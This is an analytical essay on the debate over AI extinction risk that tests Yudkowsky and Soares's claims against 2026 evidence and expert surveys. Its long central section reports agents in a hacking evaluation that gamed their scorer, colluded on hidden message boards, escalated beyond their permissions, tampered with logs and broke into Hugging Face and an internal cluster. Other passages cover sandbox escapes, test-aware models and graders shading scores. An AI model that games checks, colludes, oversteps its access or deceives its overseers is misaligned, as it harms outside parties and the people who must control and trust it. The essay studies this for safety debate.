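Barnett and colleagues ask for predictions about the AIs that companies have already trained. They say it would be unreasonable to demand a hostile superintelligence as proof, but they call a theory of how training produces motives "functionally unfalsifiable" if it predicts only what a future superintelligence will do. Every day millions of people use AI in situations that never came up in its training, often after giving it new tools, and they rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill everyone. Barnett and colleagues think Yudkowsky and Soares's theory most naturally predicts such plots. They also compare the pair's approach to theology, saying that the two foresaw neither language models nor how easily companies would get them to act friendly, yet always maintained that their theory had been compatible with the new evidence.

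One reply is that the book's theory and its rivals predict the same near-term events and differ only about the final outcome. If an AI with the wrong goals would behave well while it was weak, as in Bostrom's treacherous turn, a year without incidents fits the book's theory as well as its rivals. In a line-by-line answer to Barnett and colleagues, the forum user S.K. similarly argues that no existing model could survive without people, so a model would gain nothing by destroying humanity. S.K. adds that AIs may not "even bother to try" until they know they can escape or take over.

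This reply has a cost, which a little probability theory makes clear. Write D for the claim that the book is right about training, C for the claim that its critics are right, and E for something people observe. Then

P(D | E) / P(C | E) = P(D) / P(C) × P(E | D) / P(E | C).

If both theories make E equally likely, the last fraction is 1, and E should not change anyone's mind. So if the two theories made the same predictions about everything before the end, the behavior of today's AIs, good or bad, would not be evidence for or against the book. Yet Yudkowsky and Soares count bad behavior, such as Grok's antisemitism, as evidence in their favor.

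Their partial defense is that language models are "noisy sources of evidence", because a company trains a model repeatedly until it generates text saying it is friendly. An interviewer learns little from a job applicant's politeness to her, since he would be polite whether or not he is kind. She learns more if he is rude to the receptionist. Similarly, a lapse can be better evidence about an AI than its usual friendliness. But the strength of that evidence also depends on how often the AI lapses and whether unusual circumstances caused the lapse.

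The formula also explains why people can learn from the same events and still disagree. A skeptic who gives the book's theory a 5% chance should move to about 14% after seeing something three times as likely if the theory is right. Someone who starts at 95% should move to about 86% after seeing something three times as likely if the theory is wrong.

The theories differ on several things that people can observe now. Some steps in the book's argument apply to AIs far too weak to take over.

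| Question about existing AIs | Would favor Yudkowsky and Soares | Would favor their critics |
|---|---|---|
| Does good behavior carry over to new situations? | It appears only in situations like those in training | Training in one setting improves behavior in very different ones |
| Do AIs break rules to reach their goals? | Agents seek access and resources that nobody offered them | Agents stop when a task requires something forbidden |
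| Do AIs behave the same when nobody is testing them? | They behave worse when they think nobody is | They behave the same either way |
| Do repairs last? | Faults return in stronger models and are harder to spot | Faults become rarer and milder with each generation |

The critics' theory also needs tests like these. The critics expect people to keep finding and fixing faults all the way to superintelligence, and a good record with weak AIs can't establish that by itself.

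In *Consider chilling out in 2028*, Valentine (2025) instead proposed a test by date. People who focus on doom should "pause and seriously reconsider" if the situation in 2028 feels basically as it did in June 2025. Valentine could not say precisely what would count as feeling the same, and suspected that people in 2028 would still be saying human-level AI was imminent. This would be a fair test of forecasts about when superintelligence will arrive, but not of the claim in the book's title, which gives no date.

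### Does alignment training carry over?

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) studied this at Anthropic with older Claude models. They trained a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas, then tested it by putting it in fictional dilemmas of its own. Its misbehavior on that test fell to about zero, even though giving advice is very different from facing a temptation. Training the model on stories about AIs that behave well also helped, as did training it on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Training it directly on cases like those in the test improved its score there, but not its results in separate audits.

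Yudkowsky and Soares would expect that last result, since the model learned to pass the test and little else. The success of the advice training is harder for them to explain, because it suggests that the model learned something more general. They could reply that a model which knows what a good adviser would say also knows what its testers hope to see, and the test scores alone can't rule out that it is just giving the answers they want.

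A score of about zero also leaves room for rare failures. Suppose a model misbehaves in none of n independent trials. The highest failure rate p that would still produce such a clean record one time in twenty satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p is about 3/n.

If an AI agent misbehaves in none of 1,000 trials, its true rate of misbehavior could still be about 0.3%. At that rate, a company that ran a million such agents might see 3,000 of them misbehave. This estimate also assumes that the agents' real work resembles the test, which is the point in dispute.

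Other work at Anthropic has been less encouraging. In December 2026, Jack Lindsey of the company's interpretability team, which studies what goes on inside models, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behavior only in narrow contexts.

The two findings are compatible, because some training methods can carry over to new situations while many do not. Together they challenge both sides. Barnett and colleagues say that you get what you train for, but Anthropic often gets it only in situations close to the training. Yudkowsky and Soares say that an AI's mature preferences are vanishingly unlikely to match people's "no matter how it was trained". If some methods work much better than others on today's models, it is hard to be so confident that none will work on later ones.

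### What if the model suspects a test?

All these results come from tests, and models have become good at suspecting that they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that, in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

Suppose a model behaves perfectly whenever it suspects a test and misbehaves 10% of the time when it doesn't. If it suspected a test in 96% of trials but never in ordinary use, its testers would see misbehavior in only 0.4% of trials (0.04 × 10%) and would underestimate the rate in ordinary use by a factor of 25.

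The institute's figure does not show that Mythos 5.2 is such a model. Considering a possibility is not the same as believing it, and suspicion need not change behavior. An office worker who wonders whether a strange email is a drill from the IT department should avoid clicking the link either way. Models now have some ability to guess when people are watching, which is part of what Bostrom's treacherous turn requires, but other evidence is needed to show that they have a motive to use that ability.

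The newsletter essay *Book Review* describes another Anthropic experiment, a test for something closer to a motive. Models that were told a bad grade would get a transcript's author punished gave good grades about 74% of the time. When models with no memory of the first round were told that good grades would bring the punishment, they gave the same transcripts good grades 3% of the time. The reviewer's main complaint about Yudkowsky and Soares's book had been that it never shows why a capable AI must want anything. The experiment changed the reviewer's mind a little, because the models seemed to choose grades based on the consequences they expected, but the reviewer considers this "not yet a goal".

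If the models changed their grades to spare someone, the motive was humane, which fits Barnett and colleagues' view that AI failures look human. The behavior is still a problem for Kraus's suggestion that AIs supervise other AIs, because a monitor that doesn't report offenders is of little use.

### The Hugging Face incident

In the summer of 2026, AI agents caused damage that nobody had planned. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the company's account. OpenAI was using a set of tasks called ExploitGym to measure how well several of its models could hack. Each agent received a program with a known flaw and had to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden string, the "flag". The agents ran in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, and OpenAI did not intend them to reach the internet or each other. Some of the 898 tasks may have been impossible. OpenAI's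 models had never solved 198 of them, and 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed among themselves came from that group.

| Date (2026) | What happened |
|---|---|
| May 12 | During a training run, an agent leaves a note asking other agents for a missing file |
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices messages between agents and forbidden internet access, but the leaders who handle July's first alarm do not learn what it means |
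| Early July | Heavy agent activity knocks out an internal service. OpenAI rebuilds it, which happens to erase the agents' messages |
| July 8 | Agents in new tests set up another message board |
| July 10–13 | Agents break into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets |
| July 13–19 | Agents take administrator control of an OpenAI research cluster |
| July 19–21 | An OpenAI security alert leads staff to the agents, and the company announces its role |

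Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days inside OpenAI studying the episode for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. The three found that about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of those involved were copies of a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The rest were GPT-5.6 Sol, which is sold to the public.

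The agents were trying to pass the test. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. They believed that an automatic scorer would read the record of their actions and fail anyone who had cheated, so they began working together to fool it. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. But OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how an agent had obtained its flag, so they could have submitted their answers and passed. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the intruders reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, and that the company found no sign of tampering with its public models.

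Straight Arrow News' *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* points out that OpenAI had told the model to "pursue advanced exploitation using complex attack paths". Because the agents had orders to hack, the episode is less strange than if a customer-service bot had done the same. But Wijk and colleagues found that the instructions allowed the agents to exploit only one specific flaw in one specific program, so they still went beyond what they were permitted to do.

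OpenAI traces much of the behavior to training. Complex cheating and unauthorized messages both became more common over a training run that contributed to the model, and the training then reinforced the cheating. This fits Yudkowsky and Soares's argument that rewarding success rewards finding ways around obstacles. But it also fits the view of Barnett and colleagues, who in 2025 had listed reward hacking (getting a high score in a way nobody intended) among the most plausible future risks. In addition, the agents were trying to get a passing grade, which is close to what their training had rewarded and much less alien than the examples in the book's comparison with evolution.

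Instrumental convergence was a somewhat more accurate prediction. Some agents dropped their own tasks to collect access and credentials that might be useful to the group. Survival mattered less to them than a simple version of the theory suggests. Agents acting as recruiters looked for others with little time left and persuaded them to risk or end their own runs to gather information. Bostrom had expected software to care more about its goal than about any one copy of itself, but these agents were often helping others with different tasks.

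The agents also tampered with the records of their actions. Wijk and colleagues found false entries in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, all of them small, obvious trials of the technique. In their written reasoning, the agents aimed to fool the scorer, not people. The worst attempts to deceive people that Greenblatt (2026) describes were similar to one in which an agent gave a misleading description of a malicious code change. The agents did not try to disguise their reasoning, which is why investigators could reconstruct so much. The episode was not a treacherous turn, and it also complicates the worry about models that recognize tests, since these agents behaved badly because they knew they were in one.

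Some agents refused to take part. One called the activity "clearly infrastructure hacking" and wrote, "We should not." A few took destructive steps to stop others from copying private data. But of the 533 agents active on the board as the attack grew, more than 90% joined in, many after noting that it was unethical or outside their task. One agent stopped because of such doubts, then went ahead when another posted "GO", which it took for authorization. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes that AIs will keep one another in check, though it is not a full test of that hope because nearly all the agents were copies of one model.

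OpenAI had left off protections that it gives its customers. In a later experiment, the model's tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold when it ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. The company also says monitoring it already used elsewhere would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. A critic of the book can fairly conclude that ordinary precautions would have prevented most of the damage, and Yudkowsky and Soares can answer just as fairly that a leading company had the precautions and did not use them, and that its first repair in July lasted only days. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), researchers think better security alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

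Wijk and colleagues did not investigate two large questions: how the behavior arose in training, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. They also had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to analyze it. They did not catch the model lying but can't rule out that it did.

### How each side read the year

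On the book's first anniversary, September 16, 2026, Yudkowsky and Soares, writing with Duncan Sabien, reviewed recent events. They begin with 2025, when coding agents became able to automate hours of a programmer's work. By March 2026 Anthropic had found that its Mythos model could hack at the level of a nation-state, and in May agents began to break loose inside OpenAI. In a similar incident at Anthropic, they write, agents manipulated people instead of breaking into a company. They say OpenAI came only "kinda-sorta clean" in July, and the public learned in August that things had been much worse. Borrowing from Patel, they describe a series of secret AI "civilizations" that rose and fell over the summer, choosing leaders, acquiring resources and investigating their own mortality.

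Much of this agrees with the other accounts, but "civilization" suggests more unity than the agents had. OpenAI describes agents that got in one another's way and ignored requests to pause. The book deserves credit for expecting AIs to escape their makers' supervision and gather resources nobody had offered them, a part of Sable's story that many readers in 2025 would have called science fiction.

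Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, reports that the technology critic Paris Marx calls apocalypse scenarios a "science fictional storyline" that advertises AI companies' products and draws attention away from more ordinary harms. Wennerberg instead presumes that safety researchers believe what they say. The suspicion of hype was reasonable while people had only OpenAI's word for what its agents could do, but it is weaker now because Hugging Face reported the intrusion five days before OpenAI announced its part in it, and the outside investigators took no payment from OpenAI. The investigators did depend on OpenAI for their data, however, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report.

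A reader of the *Book Review* essay commented that the incident was a clear case of AIs wanting to pass a test. That seems right in the behavioral sense of "want" that Yudkowsky and Soares use. The reviewer's objection was partly about a more demanding sense, in which an AI has lasting goals that it would protect against change. The agents stuck to their aim for days, but nobody tried to retrain them during that time, so the incident is weak evidence about whether they would have resisted.

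The trend across incidents can also be read in two ways. Fortune (2026) describes two earlier incidents. In April, Anthropic disclosed that an early version of Mythos, told to try to escape its sandbox, had succeeded and emailed a researcher. In May, OpenAI said that another internal model, told to post results in an internal chat, had instead got around its restrictions and posted them on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. Two months later, hundreds of agents attacked a company. Yudkowsky and Soares would point to how fast the failures grew, while Barnett and colleagues would point out that each one came to light when people could still stop it, as they expect during the long period when AIs can resist control only sometimes.

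### Sable and the Riemann hypothesis

One detail in the story of Sable allows a rough check, although the story is not a forecast. Sable can settle the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed among the whole numbers. An AI-assisted proof settled the hypothesis in November 2026. No AI has started a pandemic or covered the Earth with power plants, as happens in the story.

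A few weeks without visible trouble prove little, particularly since the people in the story suffer a plague for years without suspecting an AI. But the proof does suggest that skill at advanced mathematics is a poor sign that an AI takeover is near. Companies can train AI on mathematics by grading its answers automatically, but nobody can automatically grade plans for running a secret laboratory.

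The events also happened in a different order from the story, where one AI does the mathematics, escapes and hides copies of itself all at once. Real agents got out of their sandboxes and organized in secret months before anyone had the proof. This supports the critics' expectation that dangerous abilities will arrive separately, with some early, clumsy failures that give people some practice before they face the one chance Yudkowsky and Soares describe. It is less reassuring about containment, because an AI evidently did not need Sable's mathematics to get out. The agents were also less patient than Sable. They attacked Hugging Face within days to get a better grade on a test, and they wrote down their reasons where people could read them.

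## How were the books received, and how many researchers agree?

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* sold well as soon as it came out in September 2025. Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that it had reached number 8 among nonfiction titles on Apple Books, and number 2 in Britain. Readers rated it 4.8 out of 5 on Amazon and 4.3 on Goodreads. Early buyers tend to be people who already like an author, and Aaronson had relayed a request from Yudkowsky and Soares for advance orders, which help a book onto the bestseller lists. But the reviewers held a wide range of opinions, and some had argued with Yudkowsky for years.

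Yampolskiy's book, published in 2024 by an academic publisher, seems to have drawn much less response than *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Specialists have mostly answered him in forum comments on his papers, while reviewers of the other book also responded to one another's reviews. So researchers have argued at length about whether present methods could produce a safe superintelligence, but much less about whether any method could.

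### How the reviewers divided

Some reviewers accept the conclusion that nobody should build a superintelligence now. The researcher Steven Byrnes agreed with about 90% of the book and thought its conclusion would hold even if the steps he disputed were wrong. Raymond Arnold defended its title in a post called *The Title Is Reasonable*. Mowshowitz considers Yudkowsky and Soares overconfident, but says that a large chance of losing to a superintelligence is reason enough not to build one. The physicist Michael Nielsen gave the book five stars despite seeing significant holes in its central argument. He worries mainly that even a superintelligence under people's control would badly destabilize the world and might be fatal.

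More reviewers share Yudkowsky and Soares's worry but not their near-certainty of doom. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, calls himself "a boring moderate" on the subject but recommends the book. Aaronson once thought such fears "comically premature". He is still less confident of doom than Yudkowsky and Soares, but he thinks a reader who agrees with even a quarter of the book should want governments to be more cautious. Piper says reviewers should focus on whether the title is true, and she doubts it is.

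Collier thinks it is a mistake to recommend the book just because it gets people worried. She thinks the details matter because someone who expects many AIs to improve gradually should support different research and laws from someone who expects one AI to take over suddenly. Since some people do recommend the book because it raises concern, a favorable review is weak evidence that the reviewer believes the title.

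Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist known for criticizing the hype around language models, agrees with parts of the book. In the review that Mowshowitz quotes, he accepts that an AI could go rogue, that nobody has solved alignment, and that the short-term benefits of AI may not be worth the long-term risks. But he thinks the situation is "not nearly as worrying as the authors would have you believe". He doubts that a machine smarter than people would inevitably try to eliminate them, or inevitably succeed.

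LeCun goes further and rejects the theory behind the warning, as do Barnett and colleagues. He sees no reason for a machine to want to dominate anyone, and they think that training mostly works. The blogger John Pressman also thinks alignment is far easier than the book claims, and even says that people have "solved the human values loading problem", meaning the problem of getting human values into a machine. Yet he expects humanity to fail badly on its present course.

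Other critics, including Paris Marx, say that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms that AI is already causing. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) also urges researchers and policymakers to work on risks that already concern the public instead of speculating about future ones. Alexander replies that AI could be dangerous in both ways, so evidence of one danger is not evidence against the other. This answers critics who think present harms refute the extinction argument, but not those who think journalists and legislators have time for only one AI risk.

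Readers of Aaronson's blog had a version of this argument. When one called AI takeover "futuristic" junk, Aaronson replied that in 2015 reasonable people would have said the same about machines that write college term papers and become people's friends. Another reader answered that those people would have been right to ignore the subject, because ten years of early thinking about it had achieved nothing significant. This reader thought useful alignment research mostly needs an actual AI to work on. Aaronson agreed that in 2008 he could not see what he was supposed to do about the danger, but he thinks there are now straightforward things to do.

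### Complaints about the authors and their critics

Reviewers disagreed about the writing almost as much as about AI. Transformer's reviewer, who shares the authors' worry, found the prose smug and painful, and complained about five pages on nuclear reactors. Timothy Lee, who doubts the book's main arguments, found it surprisingly well written and liked the opening chapters best. Piper preferred the second half. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, liked the first two parts but would tell people to skip the third, while another reviewer thought only the third was strong. Pressman disliked the parables because he thought a real emergency "does not begin with Once Upon a Time".

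Yudkowsky's forecasting record is a more serious problem. Collier points out that Yudkowsky doubted neural networks for years and, in the 2000s, saw little potential in deep learning, the method behind all of today's leading systems. He has since admitted the mistake but kept his conclusion. Aaronson thinks Yudkowsky was right about the main thing, and compares listing his errors about AI to listing what Churchill got wrong about German rearmament in the 1930s.

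Yudkowsky expected AI to become very powerful when most computer scientists thought the idea premature, so his views on that subject deserve attention. His record is less useful for judging his claims about what goals a trained neural network will have, because he did not expect neural networks to matter.

Yudkowsky may also have sped up the development of the AI he fears. According to Transformer, he introduced DeepMind's founders to their first major backer, and one of OpenAI's founders was an avid reader of his. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, once said that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means an AI that can do most mental work as well as people can.) This helps explain why some people who share his fears doubt his judgment about how to act on them, though it doesn't count against his arguments.

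Collier also describes MIRI as increasingly isolated in a field that Yudkowsky founded. She says its official position is that other safety researchers are deluding themselves. When Alexander was handing out grants for AI work, he asked MIRI why he should fund it instead of more prestigious groups, and it answered "moral clarity". He describes most people in AI safety as uncertain and wanting to take modest steps until the danger becomes clearer. In MIRI's view, that is like wearing a hard hat to protect yourself from an asteroid.

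Some of the critics have money at stake. Barnett and colleagues run a company that aims to automate jobs, and LeCun was working for Facebook when he wrote that nobody need fear the Terminator. There is some evidence that people in industry worry less. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked experts how far they agreed that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The average was 3.6 in industry, 3.3 among academics and 1.6 among AI safety researchers, but only about 18 respondents worked in industry and about 10 in safety. O'Donovan and colleagues surveyed a much larger sample and also found that researchers in companies were more likely to say that the public worries too much.

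These differences do not show that money changes anyone's mind, since people who fear AI may avoid jobs building it. Safety researchers also have a stake, because their jobs depend on there being a problem to solve, and Yudkowsky and Soares have a book to sell. Some of the starkest recent warnings have come from people paid by AI companies.

### What p(doom) figures mean

People in the field often sum up their views with a p(doom), a personal estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable disaster. The term got wide news coverage in September 2026, after a researcher resigned from Anthropic over the danger. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work there, then wrote that he thought the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was above 10%. Coverage included CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* and an Axios explainer,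 Scribner (2026), *Here's how AI could kill us all*.

| Person | Date | Figure | Probability of what? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yampolskiy | 2024 | 99% | An existential catastrophe caused by AI |
| Yudkowsky and Soares's institute, MIRI | 2025 | About 95–99%, by Alexander's estimate | AI wiping out humanity |
| Alexander | 2025 | Under 25% | "p(doom)", not further defined |
| Shlegeris | November 2026 | About 20% within a year | Misaligned AI ending normal life, through death, enslavement or side effects such as war |
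| Hubinger | September 2026 | Over 10% within ten years | AI killing all humans |
| MacAskill | 2025 | Roughly 1–10% | Risk from AI |
| LeCun | 2023 | Under 1% | "p(doom)", not further defined |

The figures for Yampolskiy and LeCun come from social-media posts that Field cites, and Wennerberg quotes the figures for Shlegeris and Hubinger. Alexander had to estimate MIRI's figure because, he says, its staff are "kind of cagey" about giving one.

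The estimates vary widely, but these people were not all answering the same question. Hubinger's 10% over ten years is about 1% a year if the risk is constant. Shlegeris's 20% is for a single year, so it looks about twenty times as high, but it also includes wars and other disasters that most people would survive.

The figures also mix two different judgments. If only a superintelligence could cause the disaster, then

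P(doom) = P(someone builds it) × P(doom if someone builds it).

Suppose one researcher thinks there is a 50% chance that anyone builds a superintelligence this century, and a 20% chance of disaster if they do. Her p(doom) is 10%. Another puts those chances at 10% and 99%, so his p(doom) is 9.9%. The two figures are almost identical, but only the second researcher agrees with the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book.

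A p(doom) also doesn't show what someone thinks about control. Yampolskiy accepts that an uncontrollable AI could turn out well, so his 99% estimate depends on more than his thesis that control is impossible. Christiano addressed control directly in September 2026. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, quotes him as seeing "meaningful risk" of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". Christiano has never thought that control is impossible in principle, so his warning supports the books' urgency more than their strongest claims.

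Wennerberg thinks researchers state these numbers so calmly that outsiders doubt they mean them. He says most people who expected a 20% chance of disaster within a year would be terrified, not writing carefully qualified posts about it. This helps explain how the message sounds to outsiders, but a surgeon who calmly gives a patient a 20% chance of dying can still be sincere.

### What researchers say in surveys

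Individual statements cannot show what most researchers think, because people with strong views are the most likely to give an estimate publicly. Surveys are better evidence, though the 2016 poll of AI fellows covered only when superintelligence would arrive. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, ran a much larger survey in 2023, and Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) reported the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. More recently, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reported the views of a standing panel of experts.

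| Survey | When | Who answered | Response rate | Question closest to control | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues | Autumn 2023 | 2,778 researchers who had published in six leading AI venues | 15% | How likely is "human inability to control" AI to cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment? | Median 10% |
| O’Donovan and colleagues | June–July 2024 | 4,260 authors of AI papers | 7.6% | What one thing most worries you about AI? | 4.0% named alignment or control |
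| Field | Published 2025 | 111 academics, engineers and safety researchers | About 10% | Can people always turn off AIs that behave badly? | 35% agreed that they can |
| Forecasting Research Institute | May–June 2026 | Panel of AI experts | Not comparable (standing panel) | None; the question was about deaths | Median 2% or 10% by 2100, depending on AI progress |

None of these questions tests Yampolskiy's claim that nobody could control a superintelligence even in principle. Grace and colleagues came closest to asking about control. They randomly gave each researcher one of three versions of a question about extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. For the version about "future AI advances" in general, the median answer was 5% and the mean 16.2%. Oddly, the answers were higher for the narrower version about people's inability to control AI, with a median of 10% and a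 mean of 19.4%.

Yet losing control of AI is only one way that AI could cause such a disaster, so it can't be more likely than all the ways put together. The group's 2022 survey had the same inconsistency. Psychologists have found similar mistakes elsewhere, such as people rating a deadly flood caused by an earthquake as more likely than a deadly flood, which may happen because the cause makes the event easier to imagine. So the higher figure probably does not mean that researchers are especially worried about control.

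Their answers to another question give a better idea of how many researchers would agree with Yudkowsky and Soares. Grace and colleagues asked them to assume that machines would someday do every task better and more cheaply than people, and then to divide 100% probability among outcomes from extremely good to extremely bad. That assumption is close to the "if anyone builds it" in the book's title. About 68% of researchers thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. But 38% gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, and one in ten gave it at least a 25% chance. So at most a tenth of the researchers, and probably far fewer, were as pessimistic as the book.

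Many more agreed that there is a hard problem to solve. After reading a summary of Russell's argument that an advanced AI would give people what they asked for and not what they wanted, 54% of respondents called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI. They generally did not think it was more valuable to work on at the time than other problems.

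According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of a leading association of AI researchers, declined to take part in the survey because he thought many of the questions were written from an "AI-doomer" perspective. If many unworried researchers did the same, the results would exaggerate researchers' concern.

Katja Grace, who leads the survey, answers this in *FAQ*. The invitation mentioned only the future of AI progress, and 95% of those who answered any question reached the end. The median was still 5% among researchers who had thought little or not at all about the effects of machines smarter than people. Fear of extinction is unlikely to have drawn these researchers to the survey. In a peer-reviewed version of the study, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues also report that most groups responded at similar rates.

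Grace inferred from a small informal poll that perhaps 10% of non-respondents had stayed away because of their opinions. Suppose that was true, that all of them would have answered 0%, and that the other non-respondents resembled the people who responded. Since 85% of the invited researchers did not respond, the objectors would make up 8.5% of everyone invited. The true median would then be the answer now at about the 45th percentile, which Grace reports is also 5%. So objections like Dietterich's probably did not produce the headline figure, although the phrasing of the questions might have.

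Grace and colleagues cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of the risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on how they were asked. The estimates were much lower when people first saw the odds of other rare events. AI researchers are used to numbers, so their estimates might vary less, but people also give figures like 5% when they mean "unlikely, but I can't rule it out".

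AI researchers have not been good at forecasting AI either. In 2023 they expected AI to take 27 years to solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which is one of those problems, came three years later. The researchers underestimated how fast AI would improve, but that doesn't tell us whether they also underestimated the danger.

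### Why the surveys seem to disagree

O'Donovan and colleagues, at University College London, think questions about the probability of extinction hide the variety of researchers' views. They asked respondents what one thing worried them most about AI and sorted the answers themselves. Malicious use was the most common answer (10.6%), followed by misuse (9.9%) and misinformation (8.8%). Only 3.4% named existential risk. Adding everyone who mentioned alignment and control, superintelligent or sentient AI, or human disempowerment brings the total to at most about 10%. In the same survey, 87% thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks.

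In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Ananya Karanam, a member of the team, contrasts these results with the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. But the team finished collecting answers in July 2024, more than a year before the book came out. The two surveys are also compatible, because naming a greatest worry is different from estimating a probability. A researcher could put the risk of extinction at 5% and take that risk seriously, yet still worry most about misinformation, which she sees every day.

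The results also show that talk of extinction had not crowded out concern about present harms among these researchers by 2024. Some critics complain that it does, and it may have done so in newspapers and parliaments.

Each team has defended its own sample. Grace gives the London survey's response rate as 4%, while O'Donovan and colleagues give 7.6%. The difference seems to depend on whom they count. The London team invited 99,516 people, of whom 7,595 (7.6%) started the survey, and analyzed 4,260 responses (4.3%). Either way, more than nine in ten of those invited did not take part. Unlike Grace's team, the London researchers did not pay anyone to respond.

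Field's survey is much smaller but offers more evidence about why experts disagree. He found two clusters of opinion, one that sees AI as a controllable tool and one that sees it as an uncontrollable agent. Experts in the first cluster tend to believe that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that people can always switch them off, and that others exaggerate the danger. Those in the second expect advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves. Overall, 51% of respondents expected such a drive, and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

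Field also found that 63% of the experts had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name. Those who knew more about it were somewhat less likely to think that people overstate the risks, and Field suspects that unfamiliarity explains some of the skepticism. But the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that opinion. Concern may also lead to familiarity, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety. When Field had experts read a short passage, in some cases by Russell, their opinions hardly changed.

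Newcomers seem easier to persuade. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed people before and after Soares discussed the book at Harvard. About 180 attended, and 89 answered both times. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment, if companies proceeded largely unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%. People chose from wide bands, which exaggerates the shift in the median; the mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and nobody lowered theirs. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them.

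These people had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and Soares was the speaker and a co-author of the study, so the study cannot show what the public thinks. The difference between newcomers and experts, though based on only ten experts, could mean that experts know good replies to Soares or that they made up their minds long ago.

The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts how likely AI is to directly cause a catastrophe by 2100 in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. Their median estimate is 2% if AI progress is slow, and 10% if it is rapid enough for AI to match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical work by 2030. These estimates might include a war fought with AI weapons, which need not involve any loss of control, but would exclude a takeover by AI that didn't kill many people. This survey is therefore even further from the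 books' main question than the one from 2023.

The panel gave its answers before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a survey published that autumn in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favored slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked researchers which rate of progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 35% chose a slower rate while 38% chose a faster one. Wanting to slow AI down is no longer unusual among AI researchers, though the two questions are too different to measure a change precisely, and a researcher might want to slow down because of unemployment or cybercrime rather than fear of losing control.

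## What do the books want done, and has anyone acted on it?

Yampolskiy, Yudkowsky, Soares, Russell and Bostrom all want more caution about superintelligence, but they disagree about how long people should wait before building it. Their answers depend on how strongly each doubts that people could control it.

| Author | Claim about control | Remedy | When could people build a superintelligence? |
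|---|---|---|---|
| Yampolskiy | Impossible in principle | No superintelligence without proof of control; narrow AI instead | Never, if his reasoning is right |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Impossible with present methods | A worldwide ban, with international monitoring of AI chips | Once people know how to align it |
| Russell | Unsolved, but a different design might work | A new design, and government regulation | Once scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it |
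| Bostrom | Unsolved, but may be solvable | Preparation and careful timing | Once more delay would cost more than it saved |

Some of Yampolskiy's proposals are milder than his thesis. In *There is no Proof that AI can be Controlled*, he asks for AI that people can undo, limit and understand in plain language, and says governments should consider limited moratoriums and partial bans. But he also demands a proof of control that he thinks nobody could give for a superintelligence, which amounts to a permanent ban on building one. He wants companies to build narrow AI instead, meaning systems for particular tasks, such as reading X-rays. A limit to narrow AI would be hard to enforce, because a company that improves its coding assistant a little every month may not notice when it stops being narrow.

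Yudkowsky and Soares want a ban that could later be lifted. Scher, Abecassis and other colleagues of theirs at MIRI say in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) that the ban might have to last for decades.

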